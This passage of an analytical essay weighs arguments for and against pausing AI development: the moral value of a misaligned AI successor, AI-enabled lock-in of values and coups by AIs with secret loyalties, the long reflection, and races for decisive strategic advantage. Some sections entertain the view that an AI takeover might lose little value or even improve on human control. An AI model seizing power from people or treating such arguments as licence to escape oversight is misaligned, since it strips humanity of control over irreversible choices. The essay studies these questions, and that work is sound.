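Christiano warns that compassionate people may confuse the question of whether an AI's life matters with the question of whether it would do anything good with a galaxy. A conscious AI would deserve decent treatment, but that isn't a reason to welcome everything it wants. He also worries that companies will make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts them looks like a monster.

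The standard example of an AI with worthless goals is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People who are optimistic about AI often think of it as humanity's child. Christiano says thinking of it as a corporation would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

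Barnett answers that even paperclip maximizers might enjoy making paperclips. He compares them to a person who is pleased to get a luxury watch, which he doesn't think is a much nobler thing to want than a paperclip. He also doubts that real AIs would have such odd goals, because developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

Greenblatt objects, in the discussion under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that nearly all the value in either future would come from minds deliberately trying to create it, and very little from pleasure that happened to accompany other work. He guesses that even if a misaligned AI did try to create good experiences, those experiences could easily be 100 times less valuable, by his standards, for the same amount of computing, which would make m about 0.01.

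Another commenter, Rohin, made the argument more precise with a toy model. The model assumes there are a million different sets of values that all use humanity's broad moral ideas. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and gives each an equal share of the future's resources. A misaligned AI picks S of the million at random and divides the resources equally among those. The chance that it picks yours is S in a million, and if it does, you get 1/S of the resources. Your expected share is therefore a millionth, compared with a thousandth under human guidance, so m is 0.001.

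Barnett objected that future human generations would also have different values, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. If a change in values is so bad, he said, people should worry about their grandchildren almost as much as about AI. Rohin replied that his values have more in common with those of future humans than with those of AI, because future humans will share much more of his background, though he does worry about future generations a little.

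The figure of 0.001 assumes that the AI's values are drawn at random, and Barnett's point about human writing is a good reason to doubt that. If training instead gave the AI a 50% chance of ending up with humanity's mix of values, and a random draw otherwise, m would rise to about 0.5. Such an AI would be far better than a paperclip maximizer, but avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a cosmic delay of about 50 million years.

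Barnett also argues that a future run by humans would be easy for AIs to match by utilitarian standards. Few people are utilitarians, and most would rather spend a fortune on themselves than on creating happy strangers. They also like to leave nature alone, while an AI might use the same land for computers running vast numbers of happy minds. Utilitarians who care about total welfare might prefer a huge population of modestly contented AIs to ten billion extremely rich humans.

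Greenblatt expects that people would change their minds about a lot of this if they had more time and better advice. He also thinks a minority could have a large effect. If 90 percent of people bid for status symbols, such as land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the other 10 percent could buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to create good lives. This is speculative, but it shows that an average person's spending today is a poor guide to what a human-guided galaxy would contain.

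### If satisfied preferences are all that matter

Preference utilitarianism does not necessarily make m equal to 1, even though a successful AI gets what it wants. Greenblatt agrees that on this view even a universe of paperclips could be worth a substantial amount, but he told Barnett, in the thread under Grace's essay, that one such universe could still be better than another by many orders of magnitude.

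A future run by misaligned AI might contain very few minds to satisfy. If the AI's goal were to make paperclips, simple machines could do almost all the work, and anything cleverer than a honeybee would be needed only occasionally. If only one computer in a million housed a mind with preferences, a human-guided future that used every computer to run a contented mind would be about a million times better.

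The AI might also create workers who want other things. If the most efficient way to run a factory were to enslave minds that hated the work, an AI that cared only about output would do so. If each AI wanted to make as many copies of itself as possible, they would multiply until resources ran short, and from then on most would fail to get what they wanted. Greenblatt adds that beings elsewhere in the universe may care about what happens here, and a paperclip maximizer would ignore them too.

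Greenblatt thinks indifference between a future run by humans and one run by misaligned AI makes sense only if a use of resources is good simply because somebody once wanted it. A preference utilitarian who rejects this has to ask how many minds each future would contain and how many of them would be satisfied. Greenblatt guesses that this settles the matter in favor of human control, but he doesn't claim that it does.

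### Suffering on both sides

A misaligned AI might fill the universe with suffering without having that as a goal. A commenter under Christiano's essay pointed out that pain seems to have evolved in many different animals, which suggests it may be a simple way to control behavior. An AI that built billions of workers might use pain for the same reason. Humans often feel bad when others suffer, but an AI with no rivals or partners might have no use for empathy. Another commenter noted that other intelligent life may be within reach. An AI that took that life's planets and created nothing worthwhile would be worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans.

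These are reasons to give some weight to values of m below zero. Even a small chance of a negative value can lower the expected value of m considerably. If m had a 90 percent chance of being 1 and a 10 percent chance of being −1, its expected value would be 0.8.

Human control could also lead to terrible suffering, as factory farming already does. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both misalignment and mistreatment. People might keep control of conscious machines by means that would be plainly wrong to use on other people.

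The value m is defined relative to a good human-guided future, which humanity might not achieve. Suppose human-guided futures are on average half as good as that, and an AI-run future is a quarter as good. The AI-run future would then be worth half as much as the average human-guided one, and avoiding a percentage point of takeover risk would justify a cosmic delay of 50 million years instead of 75 million. If human-guided futures were bad enough, a takeover would be an improvement, although persuading humans to behave better would also improve the future.

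### Christiano's good successors

Christiano doesn't think every misaligned AI would be worthless. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero, m is at least 0.9 for a good successor.

In his deliberately strange example, people simulate the Earth until intelligent life evolves there, then show the simulated civilization the real world and give it control. If that civilization evolved the way we did, it might be about as good as we are. If every civilization did this whenever its own AI was too dangerous, they would all in effect swap worlds, which seems better than each running a 10 percent risk of extinction.

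Selfish civilizations could exploit the arrangement by keeping their own planet and accepting someone else's. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilization first and releasing it only if it would have made the same offer to others. He also suggests that we have a selfish reason to be generous, since we might be the ones being tested.

He admits that this is "completely insane" as a practical plan. He means it to show that at least one kind of AI could be a good successor without anyone having aligned it. One reader objected that he would welcome these beings only because they would probably share many of our values, so they would be aligned in the sense that matters. If that is right, the example supports Barnett less than it first appears, because we can infer little from it about an AI that came from a commercial training run and then took power by force.

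In 2018, Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought more work could lower that estimate to zero or raise it above 90 percent. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, mainly because people who keep control can take their time over irreversible decisions, including whether to hand the universe to some other kind of mind.

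### Whether the cosmic stakes cancel out

Barnett says that AI could do much better or much worse than humans, and that without evidence we should suspend judgment. He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. He concludes that whether to delay should depend mainly on how it would affect people alive today.

Someone can be unsure which future is better without thinking that the two have equal expected value. Suppose they think there is a 50.001 percent chance that m is 0.5 and a 49.999 percent chance that it is 1.5. They have almost no idea which future is better, but their expected m is 0.99999, and avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still justify 1,000 years of cosmic delay. For anyone willing to put a number on m, the difference in value between the two futures is negligible only if expected m is even closer to 1 than this.

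Even if the expected value of m is exactly 1, a takeover could lose value by preventing people from acting on what they learn later. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If humans stayed in control until they found out which, they could keep the universe if m were 0 and give it to the AI if m were 2. The average would be 1.5, so a takeover today would lose half the value of a good future. People may never find out, or may refuse to give up power if they do. But even a one-in-a-million chance that they would find out and act on it would justify 50 years of delay for each percentage point by which the delay reduced takeover risk.

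Barnett can reply that it is silly to act on a difference between 50 and 50.001 percent. If his evidence about m is this poor, he may reasonably refuse to give any number, but then he can't use the value of the far future to decide whether to prevent a takeover. He can't use it as a reason to hurry either, because a year's delay loses only a ten-billionth of that value, much less than the differences he says he can't judge.

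Some evidence also suggests that m is more likely to be below 1 than above it, though it doesn't prove that m is close to zero. The AI would have seized power from billions of people and perhaps killed them, which is a bad sign about how it would treat other minds. Its designers would have failed to give it the goals they intended. And most of the ways an AI future could surpass a human one, such as larger populations or happier kinds of mind, would also be open to humans who kept control.

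If Barnett is right that only people alive today matter to the decision, then a ten-year pause that cut risk by one percentage point would lead to far more deaths than it prevented, provided AI medicine could have saved those people. Barnett rejects such a pause and argues that even a two-year pause with the same benefit would not be justified.

Greenblatt's estimates instead favor a pause, even without counting the value of settling space. He expects his pause to reduce the risk of AI takeover by at least five percentage points a year, and thinks a takeover would be about as bad for living people as three-fifths of them dying. Each year of the pause would then be worth as much to them as saving 3 percent of the population, while about 0.8 percent would die during the delay. To reject that pause, Barnett has to show that it would reduce the risk much less than Greenblatt thinks.

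## Whether haste would lock in flawed values

Humans could keep control of AI and still waste most of what the universe offers. One dictator might end up owning it all, or people might create trillions of conscious machines and treat them as property. If advanced AI made such a mistake permanent, delaying it could be worthwhile because of what people fixed first, even if the delay did nothing to prevent extinction or an AI takeover.

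### How good a surviving future would be

In the essay series *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) multiplies two numbers to get the expected value of the future. The first, s, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything. The second, f, is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. He puts s above 80 percent and f below 10 percent.

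If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and f, the average value of the futures in which it survives, is 10 percent of the best feasible future, then the expected value is 8 percent of that best future. Removing all the risk to survival would raise the expected value to 10 percent, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. Raising f from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

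MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds and who gets the galaxies. If there were five factors and humanity did 63 percent as well as possible on each, the future would be only about 10 percent as good as the best possible one. It could still be wonderful by present standards. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such a future as barren, since our own world with all the pain removed might also have only a tiny fraction of the best possible value.

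These numbers are judgments that depend on how demanding your idea of a great future is. Someone who thinks a rich, free and peaceful civilization would be 90 percent as good as anything possible should expect f to be much higher. If f were 90 percent, raising it to 100 percent would add only 8 points, while removing the danger would add 18.

### What better quality would repay

If a delay of T years raises the quality of the future from f to f + Δ, and lost stars are its only cost, it is worthwhile when

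Δ / f > k·c·T

This is the earlier break-even formula with quality in place of the chance of a good future. With k at 1 and c at 1 in 10 billion, one extra percentage point of quality offsets about 100 million years of delay if f was already near 100 percent. If f was 10 percent, one extra point makes the future a tenth better and offsets about 900 million years of delay.

Ord defines an "enhancement" as a change that improves every moment of the future by the same proportion. He shows that its value has the same formula as that of a cut in near-term existential risk, because both multiply the value of the whole future. For instance, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies that value by 81/80, or 1.0125.

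The last column of the table adds a 0.1 percent chance each year that some other disaster destroys civilization during the wait.

| Improvement | Proportional gain | Delay repaid, lost stars only | Delay repaid, with a 0.1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rises from 10% to 10.01% | 0.1% | 10 million years | 1 year |
| Quality rises from 10% to 10.1% | 1% | 100 million years | 10 years |
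| Survival rises from 80% to 81% | 1.25% | 120 million years | 12 years |
| Quality rises from 10% to 11% | 10% | 900 million years | 95 years |

As with AI risk, the background hazard means that a year of waiting must make the future about 0.1 percent better to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure an effect that small on the whole future, so the argument depends on whether there is a plausible way for a delay to produce it.

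### How AI could make values permanent

Rulers have never been able to control the future for long. They die, their heirs disagree with them, and rivals or inventions upset their plans. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove all of these limits.

The essay's main example comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when people go from being notably uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run to being much less uncertain. A government that dominated the world could lock in a constitution like this:

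1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI power over soldiers and police, who would by then be machines, and have it stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies still have the same goals.

No earlier regime could take the last step, which would be like the US Supreme Court asking the framers of the Constitution what they had meant. Two rival countries could also bind themselves forever with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

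Values could last in other ways. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and giving the copies every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. A future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because most citizens would be AIs designed to approve of the regime. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or their loyalty to a party.

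Early claims on space could be just as lasting. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy. Ownership of nearly all reachable star systems could therefore be decided soon after AI arrives.

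Overall, he expects the variance of the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Where speed comes in

These tools would exist after a slow transition too, but a fast one would leave people less time to decide how to use them. MacAskill thinks AI may cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress becomes extremely fast. A country with a small lead could then become far more powerful than all the others before anyone had agreed on limits.

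Leaders would also have a respectable excuse for emergency powers. New weapons might make mass surveillance seem necessary, and surveillance helps a government stay in power. A Forethought essay describes rulers who are secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive mistake could therefore come well before anyone can make a regime permanent.

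Some questions might be settled without anyone deciding them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. People could get used to this arrangement, and benefit from it, before they work out whether the AIs are conscious. MacAskill expects officials to have perhaps a few years between realizing that large-scale space settlement is coming and seeing it happen. If there are no rules by then, whoever seizes the stars first will probably keep them.

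A small group might also seize power at home. MacAskill cites work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AIs loyal to one leader, AIs with secret loyalties, and groups with sole access to AI for planning coups or cyberattacks. Strong rules and outside testing could make all three routes to power harder, but legislatures need time to pass rules and agencies to learn how to enforce them.

### What an extra year would change

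Delaying AI does not necessarily slow the transition that follows. If AI arrives in 2036 instead of 2035 and then transforms the world in two years, institutions still have only two years to cope, and may have less if chips have piled up in the meantime. MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, which would give people more time at each stage. A year added in the middle of the transition would probably do much more to protect the quality of the future than a year added before it.

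According to Ord, anyone who claims to have improved the whole future must show that the improvement would not have come eventually anyway. If people would have recognized the rights of digital minds 50 years later, recognizing them now gains only 50 years. It gains much more if AI would have made the old rules permanent before then. An advocate of delay has to show both that people would improve something during the extra time and that, without the delay, it would never have improved.

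Waiting could improve the values that get locked in through ordinary moral progress. If the British government of 1800 had been able to fix its laws forever, slavery would still be legal in its colonies and women would have no vote. Waiting until 1930 would have avoided both, though waiting only until 1801 would have changed almost nothing. If each year of delay carries a 0.1 percent risk of losing the future altogether, waiting a century for better values is worthwhile only if moral progress in that time would make the locked-in future at least about 10 percent better.

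Values could easily improve over a good century, but those of ten years from now may be no better than today's. MacAskill himself thinks the present level of democracy owes a lot to luck and is higher than we should expect if history were run again. He also names Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as countries where leaders have recently entrenched their power. If democracy is unusually strong now, a delay might mean that AI arrives when democracy is weaker. A war or pandemic during the wait could also leave the survivors less trusting and less open-minded.

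Barnett, who opposes a pause, sees no reason to think the world would be better off today if Britain had industrialized much more slowly and cautiously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks caution is always wise, but the early factory owners couldn't make their rules permanent, and later generations banned child labor.

Specific preparations are more promising than waiting for everyone to become wiser. For example, MacAskill suggests that new space laws could make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A diplomat might get such a clause accepted today because few people think it matters, so this work doesn't have to wait for a pause. A pause would help only if people used the time to work on it.

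MacAskill admits that the strongest argument against his position is that people may not be able to do much to improve the quality of the future. A reader's review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, concludes that many of his proposals may have no effect, though they should help on average.

### Whether the effects would wash out

A more basic objection comes from Barnett, who doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a pause over billions of years. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. He says supporters of a pause would have to show that it would set the world on a permanently better course, when it may only postpone a world run by AI.

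MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide, because the things that kept history changing may stop, and one outcome could then last. He also denies that extinction is the only event with lasting effects. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. The value of preventing extinction therefore depends partly on how good those civilizations would be compared with ours. If they were as good, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75 percent less than people suppose.

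This is a good answer to the claim that nothing we do can last, but it leaves open whether a particular delay would make things better or worse. If an official thinks a year's pause has a 55 percent chance of making the future 1 percent better and a 45 percent chance of making it 1 percent worse, the expected gain is 0.1 percent. That is ten million times the loss from unused stars and galaxies, but it only just offsets a background hazard of 0.1 percent. If the odds were 52 to 48, the official should reject the pause unless it also made AI safer.

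### The long reflection

One proposal for avoiding a premature choice is the long reflection, which MacAskill was discussing by 2018 and Ord later described in *The Precipice*. In Ord's passage, quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity has made itself safe and can "take our time" to work out which future would be best. People could still do things they were confident were good. They would delay only bold steps that might be irreversible, and they wouldn't need a complete theory of value before taking one. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before locking in values or spreading across the stars.

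*Long reflection*, an EA Forum entry, lists several proposed lengths for the reflection. The table shows how much of the future a delay of each length would lose, and the chance that civilization would be destroyed during the delay if the risk were only one in a million a year.

| Length of the reflection | Who suggested it | Share of the future lost to delay | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
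| Centuries or more (500 years here) | Ord | 1 in 20 million | 0.05% |
| Perhaps tens of thousands of years (20,000 here) | Greaves and colleagues | 1 in 500,000 | 2% |
| Perhaps a million years | MacAskill | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

Even a million years of reflection would put so few galaxies out of reach that raising f from 10 to 10.001 percent would make up for the loss. The risk of an existential catastrophe during that time is a much bigger problem. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters alone at about one in a million a year, so reflecting for that long makes sense only if technology has already made people much safer than they are now.

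The long reflection is therefore a weaker argument for pausing AI than it first seems. It begins after humanity has become safe, possibly with AI's help, and it postpones only irreversible decisions. A ban on claiming other stars could keep those decisions open while AI medicine went ahead. Waiting 50 years to settle the galaxy would lose about 1 part in 200 million of the future, and no one now alive would have to die because of the delay. But a ban would need enforcement, and one country might be able to ignore it. On a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

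It also isn't clear that humanity could become safe without locking something in first. If safety required a world authority that watched every laboratory, much of the future's political system would be in place before the reflection began.

### Whether AI would help people think

An advocate of speed can say that AI would be the best help people ever had with moral questions, so getting it sooner would bring wiser decisions. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, gives the main reason for doubt. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency, argues that a good long-term future requires answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He lists five ways this could go well:

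- People solve the important problems first and build the answers into AI.
- They learn how philosophical reasoning works, well enough for AI to do it alone.
- AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or by simulating them.
- Everyone stops technological progress after AI but before settling space, and reflects for thousands or millions of years.
- AIs obey their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

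Dai thinks competition and human weakness could easily spoil any of these. An obedient AI might accidentally corrupt its users' values, for example by giving them persuasive but bad arguments.

In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy, since technology already advances faster. He suspected that AI might narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be a lot of room for improvement, though he called his intuitions on this fragile. Dai replied that nobody had found a safe way to speed up philosophy with AI, and that companies would put more money into technical ability because customers pay for it. Dai later added that AI training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback, and that philosophy provides neither.

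Their disagreement affects when a pause would be useful. If Shah is right, pausing before AI can help with philosophy would deprive people of their best source of advice. Dai's view implies that continuing development would give people enormous power before they know what to do with it. He would end a first pause only once researchers could build AIs competent at philosophy and strategy, which he thinks would make later pauses much easier.

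MacAskill guesses that people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because governments are slow to adopt new tools. He would rather speed up useful applications, such as AI for forecasting and fact-checking. He also wants AIs that are uncertain about morality and care about finding out what is right, but he doubts that companies will build them, because customers want predictable answers and companies want to avoid scandals. If he is right, getting AI sooner would give people a very capable adviser that mostly repeats the moral opinions of the day.

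### How a pause could lock things in

Verdon's fear of a permanent authority matters here even if humanity leaves Earth, because a permanent dictatorship might settle the stars efficiently. If the officials who tracked every advanced chip and AI researcher were secure in office for ten years, they could use that power to stay there for the next twenty. A pause that would otherwise make the future 1 percent better gains nothing if it also raises the chance of a permanent and worthless tyranny by one percentage point.

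Forethought warns that a slowdown run by one leading country or one central project could produce a single, extremely powerful ruler. MacAskill prefers a lead shared among several companies in one country, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a project that includes the whole world.

The risk of locking in flawed values also depends on when a pause happens. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* argues that people could lock in their values before an AI could take over. A powerful group already has strategic advantages and might need only moderately capable AI, while an AI would have to build its power from nothing. A pause would help safety research most once AI can do most of the work, but that may therefore be a dangerous time to stop. By then a government might no longer need human soldiers or officials, who can refuse orders. An earlier pause would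 be less useful to safety researchers but would leave more people able to refuse.

Agreements that expire would reduce the danger of locking in flawed values. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. But Intelsat gave nobody control over other countries' computers, so the people running it had much less to lose when the interim terms ended than people running an AI project with that control would.

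## Racing to control the reachable universe

Someone who expects the first very capable AI to decide who owns the stars may oppose a pause even if it would make AI safer, because a rival could use the time to get there first. The argument runs:

1. The first developer or country to build very capable AI gets a lead that lasts.
2. The lead grows into dominance over everyone else on Earth.
3. Whoever dominates the Earth also gets the rest of the reachable universe.
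4. The possible winners would do very different things with it.
5. So the right people should get there first, even if hurrying adds some danger.

### Where the argument comes from

The central concept, decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

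Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, extended the idea to the universe. He said that if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing a restructuring of OpenAI, dates the remark to 2020, while other accounts date it to 2019. Altman went on to say that it would be wrong for one group of investors to have all this, so he was talking about who should own the gains, not arguing that OpenAI had to hurry.

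OpenAI's founders made the case for hurrying in private emails that became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman told Musk in May 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails to support its side of the case. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed turning OpenAI into a company in 2018 and a government project later.

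That September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". All three feared that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. But Brockman and Sutskever thought the structure Musk wanted could make him a dictator. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes their warning about his "absolute control".

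Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. He also wants them to be far enough ahead that they can use some of that time for safety work. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance".

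### Whether a lead lasts

OpenAI's history is evidence that a lead in AI doesn't last. In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0 percent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Six years later OpenAI was calling itself the leading AI lab, and Musk was running a competitor he had founded in 2023. Musk's forecast may have been right as stated, since OpenAI did get far more money, but Google's lead hadn't kept rivals out.

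By May 2025, Altman also no longer expected a single winner. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort". His judgment deserves some suspicion because investors stood to gain from removing the cap (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

National leads look fragile too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. These shares don't measure whose models are better, but they suggest that either country could quickly reproduce much of what the other discovers.

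Past leads may be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most AI research. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models two competing economies after AGI arrives. Copying narrows the gap in the quality of their AI at a rate a and the gap in how widely they use it at a rate b. But wider use also generates experience that improves the leader's AI, with strength β, and better AI leads to wider use, with strength ρ. In the simplest case, where copying narrows both gaps and hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if

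a × b > β × ρ

If copying closes each gap at a rate of 0.25 a year and the feedbacks are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1, the lead fades, because the product of the copying rates (0.0625) is greater than the product of the feedbacks (0.005). If both copying rates are 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9, the lead grows, because the first product (0.04) is less than the second (0.81).

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average 30 percent richer.

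These shares aren't probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as a forecast. He sampled the technology gap's own yearly growth rate uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs start with a positive rate, which makes a lead in AI compound. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations therefore show only that a short lead could become enormous if AI speeds up AI research enough.

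### Whether a lead becomes dominance

When economies grow very fast, a small gap in time can mean a large gap in wealth. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, who spread out along the road even though they stay the same number of seconds apart. A country two years behind would have a quarter of the leader's output if output doubled every year, but it would catch up once the leader's growth slowed.

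Dominance is more likely to last if bigger economies also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. Its output at time t is then Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets the speed. If one country has 60 percent of world output and the others, trading as a bloc, have 40 percent, the country starts with 1.5 times the bloc's output. By the time the country's economy has grown tenfold, it produces six times as much as the bloc, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, 51 times as much. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

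The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

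Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. Their AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. The US government could prevent this only by blocking sales that make the country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a group of allies is the most likely to try this, by extending today's restrictions on chip exports.

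The White House wants to establish global dominance partly "through technology exports". Exports could make other countries depend on American companies, but they would also spread the technology that Davidson thinks a country would have to withhold.

A single company would find it even harder to outgrow everyone else. Davidson imagines a company that owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before rivals match its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the world's $400 trillion. He estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. However, he now thinks faster growth is more plausible, because AI might improve a lot before the expansion starts.

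### Whether dominance reaches the stars

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Davidson argues that claiming the solar system's resources could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output would eventually lose its advantage as others caught up, but if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system before they did, it could keep that share.

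It's much less clear that a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything in space. Other countries would see this coming and might use force to stop it, a possibility Davidson deliberately leaves out. He thinks a winner-takes-all race for space is plausible but doesn't claim to know.

A short head start matters surprisingly little beyond the solar system. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Among ships traveling there at nearly the speed of light, one that launched a year late would still arrive first if it were one part in a million faster. The early launcher keeps its advantage only if nobody can build faster ships or if it stops its rivals from launching.

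### Whether it matters who wins

A commenter under Grace's essay observes that some people accept that AI is dangerous but race anyway, because they think things will go better if their own country builds it first. He considers this mostly a factual disagreement about how bad the future would be if another country won.

A fair comparison between your own side's victory and the other side's would include the chance that your own side turns out badly. Sutskever and Brockman, for example, were worried about a future dictator in their own company. People can easily miss this risk if they compare the best version of their own victory with the worst version of the other side's.

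The actors best able to take everything may be the ones nobody should want to win. Davidson thinks a free country would struggle to keep its technology from spreading, because its companies compete and many citizens would object to shutting out other democracies. A small group that had seized power in a coup would find it easier to keep the technology to itself. Another commenter under Grace's essay adds that a winner-take-all race favors the least ethical and least cautious competitors.

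### When racing pays

Racing makes the future better on average only if, roughly,

(gain in the chance that the better side wins) × (difference in value between the two futures) > added existential risk

The difference in value is the share of a good future that would be lost if the worse side won. Suppose racing raises the better side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, and the worse side's future would be 20 percent less valuable. Racing then gains 6 percent of a good future's value (30 points × 20 percent), which justifies at most about 6 percentage points of added existential risk. The table gives the limit for other cases.

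| Value lost if the worse side wins | Racing adds 5 points to the better side's chance | 30 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 points of risk | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 100% | 5 | 30 | 60 |

In the last row, a universe run by the other side is no better than an empty one. Anyone who thinks it would be worse than empty can justify even more risk. Brockman rejected that view in a January 2018 email to the other founders, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and wanted the company to take a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War phrase meaning that living under communism is better than dying in a nuclear war.

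The size of the reachable universe cancels out here, as it does in the choice between speed and safety, so it doesn't justify taking a larger risk to win the race.

The formula also assumes that the first to build very capable AI gets everything. If that is uncertain, the gain has to be multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose the chances are 50 percent each that the lead lasts, that a lasting lead becomes dominance, and that dominance extends to space. The chance of all three is then 12.5 percent, so the limit in the example falls from 6 points of added risk to 0.75. The limit would be higher if each step made the next very likely.

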